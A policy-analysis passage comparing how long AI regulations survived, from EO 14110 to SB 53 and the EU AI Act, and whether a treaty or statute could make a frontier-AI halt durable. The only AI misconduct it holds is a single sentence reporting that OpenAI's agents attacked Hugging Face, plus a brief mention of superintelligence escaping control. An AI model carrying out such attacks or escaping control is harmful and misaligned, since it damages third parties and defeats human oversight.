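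| Measure | Instrument | Who undid it | Days from issue to loss of force | Had duties begun? | Replacement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | President Trump | 30 Oct 2023 to 20 Jan 2025: 366 + 82 = 448 | Yes | Voluntary sharing of models, June 2026 | The Defense Production Act; CAISI and its testing agreements |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | Commerce Department, by non-enforcement | 15 Jan to 13 May 2025: 16 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 13 = 118 | No | Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Older controls on China, in doubt for a year |
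| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | EU regulation | Parliament and Council | 1 Aug 2024 to 27 Jul 2026: 730 − 5 = 725 | No | Mostly the same duties, 12 to 16 months later | The Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | State legislature and governor | 17 May 2024 to 14 May 2026: 730 − 3 = 727 | No | Narrower law, from January 2027 | Duties to notify people and explain decisions |
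| Order on Claude Fable 5 | Export-licensing letter | Commerce Department | 12 to 30 Jun 2026: 18 | Yes | Commitments by Anthropic | The power to send another letter |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | EU regulation | Nobody | 1 Aug 2024 to 1 Dec 2026: 730 + 122 = 852 so far | Yes | None needed | All the duties |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Nobody | 29 Sep 2025 to 1 Dec 2026: 365 + 63 = 428 so far | Yes | None needed | All the duties |
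| Chip export controls on China | Export regulations | Nobody | 7 Oct 2022 to 1 Dec 2026: 1,461 + 55 = 1,516 so far | Yes | None needed | The licence requirement, with easier approval for some chips |

Colorado's act lasted the longest of the five rules that fell, but it never applied to anyone. The main duties of the Diffusion Rule and the EU's high-risk rules never applied either. Only the reporting duty and the order on Fable 5 ever bound a company. The reporting duty applied for at most 358 days, counting from the Commerce Department's deadline of 28 January 2024, and the order applied for 18 days.

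The three measures that never applied were all stopped shortly before their start dates. The Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before exporters had to comply, the EU's delay took effect six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply, and Colorado replaced its act 47 days before it was due to take effect. Companies lobby hardest then because they can still avoid most of the cost. Once a rule applies, companies that have paid to comply gain less from its repeal, and some may prefer that their competitors have to comply too.

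Rules also tended to last longer when more people had to agree to undo them. A president or a single department undid the executive order, the Diffusion Rule and the Fable order, and none of the three lasted more than 448 days. The two statutes that legislatures changed were about two years old at the time. The chip controls on China are an exception. The Commerce Department could have lifted them as quickly as it dropped the Diffusion Rule, but it has kept them for four years under presidents of both parties. They probably survived because Republicans and Democrats both want to slow China down. A halt would also restrict American companies, so it could not count on the same support.

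### Limits of the comparison

The Trump administration undid three of the five measures, including its own order on Fable 5, and went to court against a fourth. The pattern may therefore have more to do with one president than with AI law. Earlier administrations revoked fewer orders on taking office. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* counts eleven Obama orders that Trump revoked in 2017, nine Bush orders that Obama revoked in 2009, and twenty-five Clinton orders that Bush revoked in his first year. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda.

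The measures were also weak or untested when they fell. No court had ruled on whether Biden could demand the reports, or on whether Colorado's act was constitutional. The EU's high-risk duties lacked the standards that were supposed to explain them. Nobody knows whether a strong rule with a working enforcement agency and a few court victories would have fallen as easily.

The rules that lasted may have survived because they require little. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly require developers to write documents, test models and report incidents. Stronger state provisions never took effect because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Governor Hochul negotiated away New York's ban on releasing dangerous models. The surviving rules are also new. By December 2026, SB 53 had applied for only eleven months, and the Commission had not yet fined anyone under the EU's rules.

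### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) examines every executive order that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates how long something lasts and what shortens its life, and finds that an order's lifespan depends both on its own features and on later changes in the political climate. Thrower's later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, explains that orders issued during conflict between the president and Congress tend to last longer because they are better made and have wider agreement.

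By that measure, Executive Order 14110 should have been fairly durable, since Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it. But its reporting duty relied on powers Congress had granted in 1950, so Biden did not need the House's votes and did not have to compromise with the people who later wanted to repeal it.

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) extends Thrower's data to January 2021 and covers nearly 6,500 orders. Of the non-ceremonial orders, 74% have never been revoked. The average chance that an order would be revoked in the next full presidential term was 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Biden's order was probably at greater risk than average, because these figures include many obscure orders and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal his.

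A halt begun by executive order could also end without a change of party. Most of the orders that presidents revoked had come from their own party, and in 29% of cases the president had signed the order himself. A president who began a halt this way could revoke the order after a few months of pressure.

Lowande and Poznansky's main finding is that presidents are less likely to revoke orders that directly release, move, alter or assign government property or staff than orders that set rules for the future. Presidents revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second. Within the next full presidential term, and allowing for political conditions, orders in the first group were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked. The researchers' example is Trump's border wall. Biden paused construction in 2021, but the miles already built still stand. The categories are rough because they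 classified the orders from their wording, 63% of them by computer, and did not check what each order had achieved.

The reporting duty in Biden's executive order was a rule about future conduct. It produced information only while the government kept asking for it, and reports on training plans go out of date within months. The documents that agencies had already published under the order, such as NIST's advice on secure software development, lasted longer.

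This finding is bad news for a halt, which officials would also have to keep enforcing. Suspending it would have permanent results, such as the models that companies train during a lapse or the H200s that Nvidia ships to China. Lowande and Poznansky describe a similar problem with the more than $7.4 billion worth of surplus military equipment that the federal government has given local police. Later presidents had trouble undoing that policy because the police already had the equipment. A halt would gain some of the border wall's durability only if it changed something physical, for example by moving chips out of private data centres.

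*Persistent unilateral action*, an article built on a formal model, gives a more hopeful account of presidential orders. It argues that a group too weak to win in Congress may need a friendly president to act first, because the new policy can strengthen the group and soften its opponents. Biden's order may have helped a little in this way, since state legislators later borrowed from it, but it did not soften the opposition in Washington before Trump took office.

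### Whether a law creates its own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows six American reforms after they were adopted. He studied reforms that help the general public but lack powerful supporters. Rules against catastrophic AI risk fit that description, because the cost falls on a few rich companies and the benefit, if there is one, is a disaster that does not happen. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), Patashnik found that reforms lasted best when they changed institutions or the way officials make policy. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that his main lesson was that the political battle continues after a law passes.

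Two of his cases show the difference. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and then abolished the agency that had set their fares, so no office was left to run the old system. Airlines also rebuilt their routes and businesses around competition. Congress simplified the tax code in 1986 but left its tax committees as powerful as before, and they added tax breaks back over the following years.

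The AI cases mostly fit the pattern that rules are more likely to last when a body already exists to enforce them. The EU created the AI Office, and the Omnibus gave it more power while postponing other parts of the Act. Biden's reporting duty created no comparable body. The high-risk rules depended on national authorities, many of which did not exist when the delay came. This does not prove that the AI Office protected the EU's frontier rules, which also had fewer European opponents.

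Patashnik's work builds on research into policy feedback, the ways a policy changes the politics around it. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), a review of four books on welfare states and economic policy, collected no new data but gave the field its basic terms. It describes two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives that lead them to defend the policy, and they supply information that shapes how people understand an issue. Pierson also warned that most of the evidence at the time was anecdotal.

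Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is the classic example of the first mechanism. President Johnson was confident that older people would defend their new benefits. Patashnik and Zelizer call the programme a tremendous political success, but add that it did not lead to the similar coverage for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for.

No rule on frontier AI has given a large group of people a benefit as visible as Medicare paying a hospital bill. The state laws' defenders are instead the developers who helped shape some of them. Companies that already publish safety frameworks lose little when the law requires them to, but under a halt they would have strong reasons to lobby for repeal, and so would chipmakers and their investors. Enforcing a halt could create an industry of auditors and monitoring equipment makers, but it would be far smaller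 than the industry it policed.

*How long do policy changes matter?*, a study of American state referendums, finds no evidence of feedback, in which policies create their own support. It attributes their survival to people losing interest after the vote, so that nobody tries to change the result. If that is right, a little-known rule is safer than a famous one. Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, which survived his own 2025 rollback, is a small example. A halt could not last this way, because some of the world's most valuable companies would not lose interest in it.

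Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tested a more directly political explanation. They traced every domestic programme the US government created between 1971 and 2003. Contrary to the belief that federal programmes live forever, programmes commonly ended, and Congress commonly reorganised others. A Congress was most likely to end, change or cut a programme when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme.

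Berry and colleagues' study applies only by analogy, because Congress did not undo any of the five AI measures. A change of party fits the loss of Executive Order 14110 and the Diffusion Rule. It loosely fits the EU, where right-wing parties gained seats in the European elections of June 2024, a few weeks after the AI Act's adoption. It does not fit Colorado, where Democrats controlled the legislature throughout and the same governor signed both laws. The study is more useful as a warning about 2027. If Democrats passed a strict AI law with few Republican votes, the law would be at greatest risk when Republicans next won Congress.

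### The threshold that outlived its order

The most durable part of Executive Order 14110 was its threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislators put the same threshold in SB 1047, and BIS used it in its draft reporting rule in September 2024 and in the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights in January 2025. None of these measures survived, but California adopted the threshold in SB 53, New York followed in its amended RAISE Act, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used it in the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

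The number probably survived because it was easy to copy and politically harmless on its own. Legislators who needed to define a frontier model could use a figure that the federal government had already used and that developers knew how to measure their models against. This is close to Pierson's second mechanism, in which people learn from a policy how to think about a problem. State legislators could still use what they had learned after Trump's revocation cancelled the duty.

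SB 53 kept the compute threshold from Biden's order but changed the duty attached to it. The order required notice of planned training runs, while SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports. No state has adopted the advance notice that a halt would need. SB 53 also left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data.

In October 2023, 10^26 operations was above the training compute of any publicly known model. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept doubling every six months, it has grown about seventyfold in the 37 months to December 2026. A reporting law can still work after that growth, because it just covers more developers. A halt at 10^26 would have to deal with models that already exceed the threshold, and with the many companies that could by then afford to train another.

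### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also rolled back a safety commitment. In September 2023, a month before Biden's order, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026, after 889 days, which was longer than any of the five government measures that were rolled back had lasted.

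The policy was voluntary, but it had some effect while it stood. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies of their own within months of the policy's publication.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And Anthropic might be unable to meet the safeguards for the most capable models on its own; it cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least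 careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, when a pause would be most needed and would hurt the company most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

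Critics saw a broken commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Anthropic could always change the policy without any outsider's agreement. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, although the July version keeps the section on competitors.

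Anthropic's argument about competition is a reasonable objection to a pause by one company, and supporters of a halt can use it too. If a developer cannot safely stop alone, only a rule that binds its competitors can make it stop.

GovAI says that frameworks like Anthropic's also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes a company's promise enforceable while it remains in the framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic complies with SB 53 partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California might not have been able to enforce the pledge to pause even before the company dropped it.

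## Arguments for and against building a halt on existing law

People who want to stop or slow frontier AI disagree about how much today's laws can help them. Three detailed plans start with measures that governments already have, or had until recently, and add stricter ones later.

### Three plans that build up in stages

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty that MIRI wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Clusters of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or their equivalent would be allowed only in monitored data centres. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which has cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a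 year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years.

The treaty's limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act. Anyone with 1,000 H100s could reach it in less than two weeks at full speed, so the treaty's inspectors would have to deal with many more companies than the fifteen or fewer that BIS expected its draft reporting rule to cover. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted amount.

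Scher and colleagues also list steps governments could take now, including locating AI chips, studying controls that manufacturers could build into chips, opening direct lines between American and Chinese officials, and setting up a government team to assess models. Some of this work has begun under existing law. CAISI tests models, and under its November 2026 rule, BIS will get monthly reports on some chips sent to Southeast Asia and Brazil. According to MIRI's summary of the agreement, monitoring and enforcement would use "existing state assets and legal frameworks".

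In the draft, Scher and colleagues then describe a hypothetical path with six stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and share some information. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems every year and give notice of major training runs. In the third they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. American law already falls short at the second stage, because the government cannot tell China about training runs that companies no longer have to report.

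In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. AI development would continue slowly under a deal that Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares to arms control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that countries would send all new AI chips to two kinds of data centre. One kind would do research and publish everything that happens there, with inspectors from several countries on site. The other kind would serve customers privately, over connections too slow for efficient training.

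In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency act in 2027, but Kokotajlo said it "doesn't really change the situation" because the companies would still be racing. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because China is more likely to accept rules that the United States already applies at home. The group knows Congress is gridlocked, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

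The third plan comes from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes capping training at 10^27 operations and running a model at 10^20 operations a second. Companies would have to report training above 10^25 operations, under either a new law or powers that officials already have. Legislators would also make developers liable, without proof of carelessness, for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and would let judges stop dangerous training. Aguirre thinks licensing may take too long to set up, so he wants liability first.

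Aguirre's cap is a thousand times looser than MIRI's, and any developer near it would already be far above the thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act. Existing law would therefore provide more of the preparation for his plan than for MIRI's. But he would accept a cap set by executive order, which the next president could revoke on taking office.

### What existing laws leave behind

A government that ordered a halt after an AI disaster might have only days to decide which data centres to check, whom to send and what counts as a training run. Officials can work out much of this beforehand under weaker laws. The EU's AI Office already has a legal definition of the models it supervises and a panel of experts to advise it. Frontier developers employ people who write safety frameworks, and several states identify those developers in the same way. The order on Claude Fable 5 showed the risk of acting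 without preparation, because Anthropic could obey it in time only by cutting off everyone's access.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes this approach further. It proposes that countries expand their existing rules to require approval before training, and that an international agency certify each country's system. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The United States could start from its current export controls, which already let officials refuse chips to particular countries.

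Existing law can also give officials information they would not otherwise get. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. But the office was slow to act.

This argument assumes that the institutions will still be working when a government needs them. CAISI survived the repeal of Biden's order but has weakened since. Its staff know how to test models, but finding hidden chips takes different skills.

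### Why cheap rules might not support an expensive one

Other supporters of a halt doubt that small laws lead to large ones. Biden's reporting duty prohibited nothing, yet it was revoked within fifteen months. AI companies would fight a halt much harder, because it would take away the product they have built their businesses around.

Disclosure laws give regulators no power to order a halt, and that would remain true if twenty more states passed SB 53. A weak law can also hinder a stronger one. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make its own narrow orders the only federal remedy for an imminent catastrophic risk.

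Incremental laws also take time. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and Colorado spent two years on a law that never applied. If superintelligence could arrive by 2030, as the AI Futures Project's scenario assumes, supporters of a halt who spend three years on transparency laws might have no time left to win one.

In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued for campaigning directly for a complete shutdown, saying that Plan A is more complicated and can fail in more ways. Another said that a ban on all AI progress could not last forever, and that the world would face the same choice when it ended.

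Trying to legislate a halt directly has not worked so far either. The Sanders–Casar bill has not left committee, although its sponsors could cite alarming incidents over the summer. Disclosure rules may still help their cause indirectly. The sponsors learnt of those incidents largely because companies made them public, and a legal duty to disclose would make it harder for companies to hide future ones.

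### The case for keeping rules easy to repeal

People who oppose or are unsure about a halt may find the rollbacks reassuring. Legislators wrote the first frontier rules with little evidence about which dangers were real and which measures would work, and the rules relied on thresholds that go out of date. Voters should be able to correct such mistakes, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order.

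Mistaken restrictions also harm people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. During a long halt, people could die waiting for those cures, even if governments eventually lifted it.

Governments can also abuse the power to stop AI, and the order against Anthropic showed how little they may have to explain. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar worry about Plan A. If most business and political work soon runs on AI, a government with physical access to the data centres could read nearly all of it. The plan includes some privacy protections, but the post argues that governments could easily drop them while keeping the access.

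IFP wants governments to choose measures that would be useful even if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid regulatory systems that officials are likely to misuse. It supports transparency laws, a larger CAISI and research on verification. It would steer resources away from the riskiest automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold set by careful analysis. This approach leaves much of the preparation for a halt in place without committing anyone to one.

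Supporters of a halt answer that halting unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than failing to halt when it is necessary, because governments can lift a halt but nobody can regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. The argument is convincing if the risk is anywhere near 10%, and much less so if it is tiny.

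Easy repeal also lets governments drop a rule for reasons unrelated to its merits, as BIS did when it suspended its Affiliates Rule during trade talks with China.

### From rolled-back rules to a failed halt

The pessimistic argument is that governments rolled back the first AI rules for reasons that would also apply to a halt, that they would roll back a halt faster because it would cost more, and that a halt built on those rules would end with them.

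The rollback was incomplete, since three of the eight measures compared earlier still apply. Two of those, the EU's duties on frontier models and the American chip controls on China, are closer to what a halt needs than the Colorado law or the EU's high-risk rules were.

Only some of the reasons for the rollbacks would apply to a halt. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late. A limit on training compute, by contrast, needs little more than a number and an agreed way of counting. But a halt would be just as vulnerable to a change of president as Biden's order was, and chip companies would lobby against it as they did against the Diffusion Rule.

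Companies fight harder when they have more to lose, but a government would probably adopt a halt only after public opinion had changed a great deal, perhaps because of a disaster, so the halt would start with far more support than Biden's reporting duty ever had. The chip controls on China also show that an expensive rule can last. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when the government restricted sales of its H20 chip, and the controls remain in force after four years. But the government agreed within months to license H20 sales again, and then approved sales of the more powerful H200. Support for a halt could fade gradually too, especially if the halt worked and no further disaster happened.

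Whether a halt would survive the rollback of older rules depends on how it used them. If a president imposed it through an existing regulation, it could fall with that regulation, much as the Diffusion Rule put an older chip control in doubt. If Congress passed a separate statute that copied SB 53's definition of a frontier developer and gave the work to CAISI, California could repeal SB 53 without affecting the federal statute.

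How long the halt must last also matters. A halt that lasted less than a year, as Biden's reporting duty did, might give diplomats enough time to negotiate, but MIRI's moratorium might have to last decades. Suppose a halt had an 11% chance of repeal in each presidential term, the average that Lowande and Poznansky found for executive orders. Its chance of surviving seven terms, or 28 years, would be 0.89^7, or about 44%. If a second essential country independently faced the same risk, the chance that both would keep the halt would be about 20%. The risk of repeal may fall after a rule's early years, which would improve these odds, but a halt would also be far more controversial than an average executive order.

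### Whether a treaty would last longer

A treaty might hold governments to a halt when domestic law cannot. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how countries can leave comparable treaties. The table gives the main examples.

| Treaty | How a country can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
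| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Only North Korea has left, and many governments do not recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
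| New START (2010) | Three months' notice; ten-year term with one extension of up to five years | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

Most of these treaties lasted far longer than the AI rules. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force for almost thirty years, while none of the five AI measures that governments undid lasted much more than two. But the comparison favors treaties, because it leaves out the agreements that governments never managed to conclude. A treaty can also remain in force while a party ignores it, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention.

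The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the closest precedent for a halt because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a technology that both might have wanted later. Either country could leave without anyone else's agreement if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the nation. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, and a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members who thought Congress should have voted. Russia signed a new arms treaty with the United States the following May, so leaving did little diplomatic damage. A president who wanted to leave an AI treaty could give almost the same reason as Bush.

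Finke notes that none of these treaties specifies when its restrictions have achieved their purpose. They mostly set out how one country can leave before then. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the limits, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

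Finke would also allow a country to withdraw on four months' notice, about the time the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the exit clause. But if a treaty is too hard to leave, a government that wants to get out may secretly break the rules instead.

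Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. A departing country would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters under international supervision. That condition matters more than the notice period, because a country that kept the example cluster of 100,000 H100s when it left could exceed the draft's limit within hours.

A government that had decided to leave seems to have little reason to give up its chips first. The draft addresses this by letting other countries take "protective actions" against it, starting with sanctions and ending, as a last resort, with military strikes on data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk a major war, and a halt depends most on those two countries.

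### Proposals to make a halt harder to undo

A statute could give government inspectors the right to enter data centres. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a right at American nuclear power plants, where it stations its own staff. Only Congress could remove the right to enter data centres, but a president could still leave the inspectors' posts empty.

A weakness of MIRI's draft treaty is that the United States or China might be able to block an inspection of its own site. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspicious site to inspectors, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Even so, no country requested one of these inspections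 in the convention's first 25 years.

Plan A relies less on officials. If research data centres published everything, outsiders could see a violation even when the government preferred to ignore it. But publishing everything would teach more companies how to train frontier models. Plan A presents this as a benefit because it spreads power, whereas Scher and colleagues want to restrict the same research. If a Plan A deal broke down, more companies could join the race.

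IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. Congress could cut that money in any annual budget, so fees on developers or a fund outside the budget process would be more secure. Even then, the agency's own director could decline the money, or Congress could reduce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next payment, and Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

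Fixed dates offer little protection by themselves, since the EU has postponed several. Finke warns that if a limit has an end date, developers can prepare for that day and companies will know exactly when to lobby against renewal. New START expired on a date known years in advance, and nothing replaced it. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would continue unless the council changed it, with a review conference every three years. This makes the halt more durable, but it also makes a mistaken one harder to end.

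Reciprocal obligations would give foreign governments a reason to object when one country drops a rule. No other government had much to lose when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Reciprocity would also weaken the main argument against a halt in one country, which is that companies elsewhere would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

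But China would have to want the deal. The blogger who criticised Plan A doubts that it would, because China leads in many industries and may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI threatens its future. A co-author of the plan replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to make a deal. The blogger also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, the American president and Xi Jinping shout at and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new training method. Governments are unlikely to make such a serious commitment without knowing how they would settle disputes.

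Most rules lapse when officials stop enforcing them, but controls built into chips would keep a halt in place if officials did nothing. Aguirre describes chips that perform a set amount of training and then stop working until officials issue a new permit. A government could still end the halt by issuing permits freely. Scher and colleagues therefore mention an option in which new chips would need approval from several countries, so that no government could restart training alone.

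Scher and colleagues disagree with Aguirre about whether the verification technology is ready. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues think remote checks are at an early stage and that owners could avoid them, for example by refusing to install an update, so inspectors would need physical access at first. IFP, which has doubts about slowing AI, wants CAISI and industry to develop this technology together and build a fully verifiable data centre. Research on verification is one of the few steps that people on different sides of the debate support, and it could begin without a new halt law.

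Plan A also includes a more drastic safeguard, which is to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster. On that estimate, a deal that allowed a hundredfold increase and then collapsed would leave the world in a race about ten times faster than before. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls this build-up of computing power "dry tinder". *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that researchers would also know more about making AI safe by then, which would reduce the danger.

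Destroying the data centres would remove that fuel, but the threat would be credible only if each country let its rival cripple part of its economy. The blogger warns that a government might use this power in an unrelated quarrel, or because its leader was unstable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI project has become dangerous, and the experts governments would have to consult often disagree.
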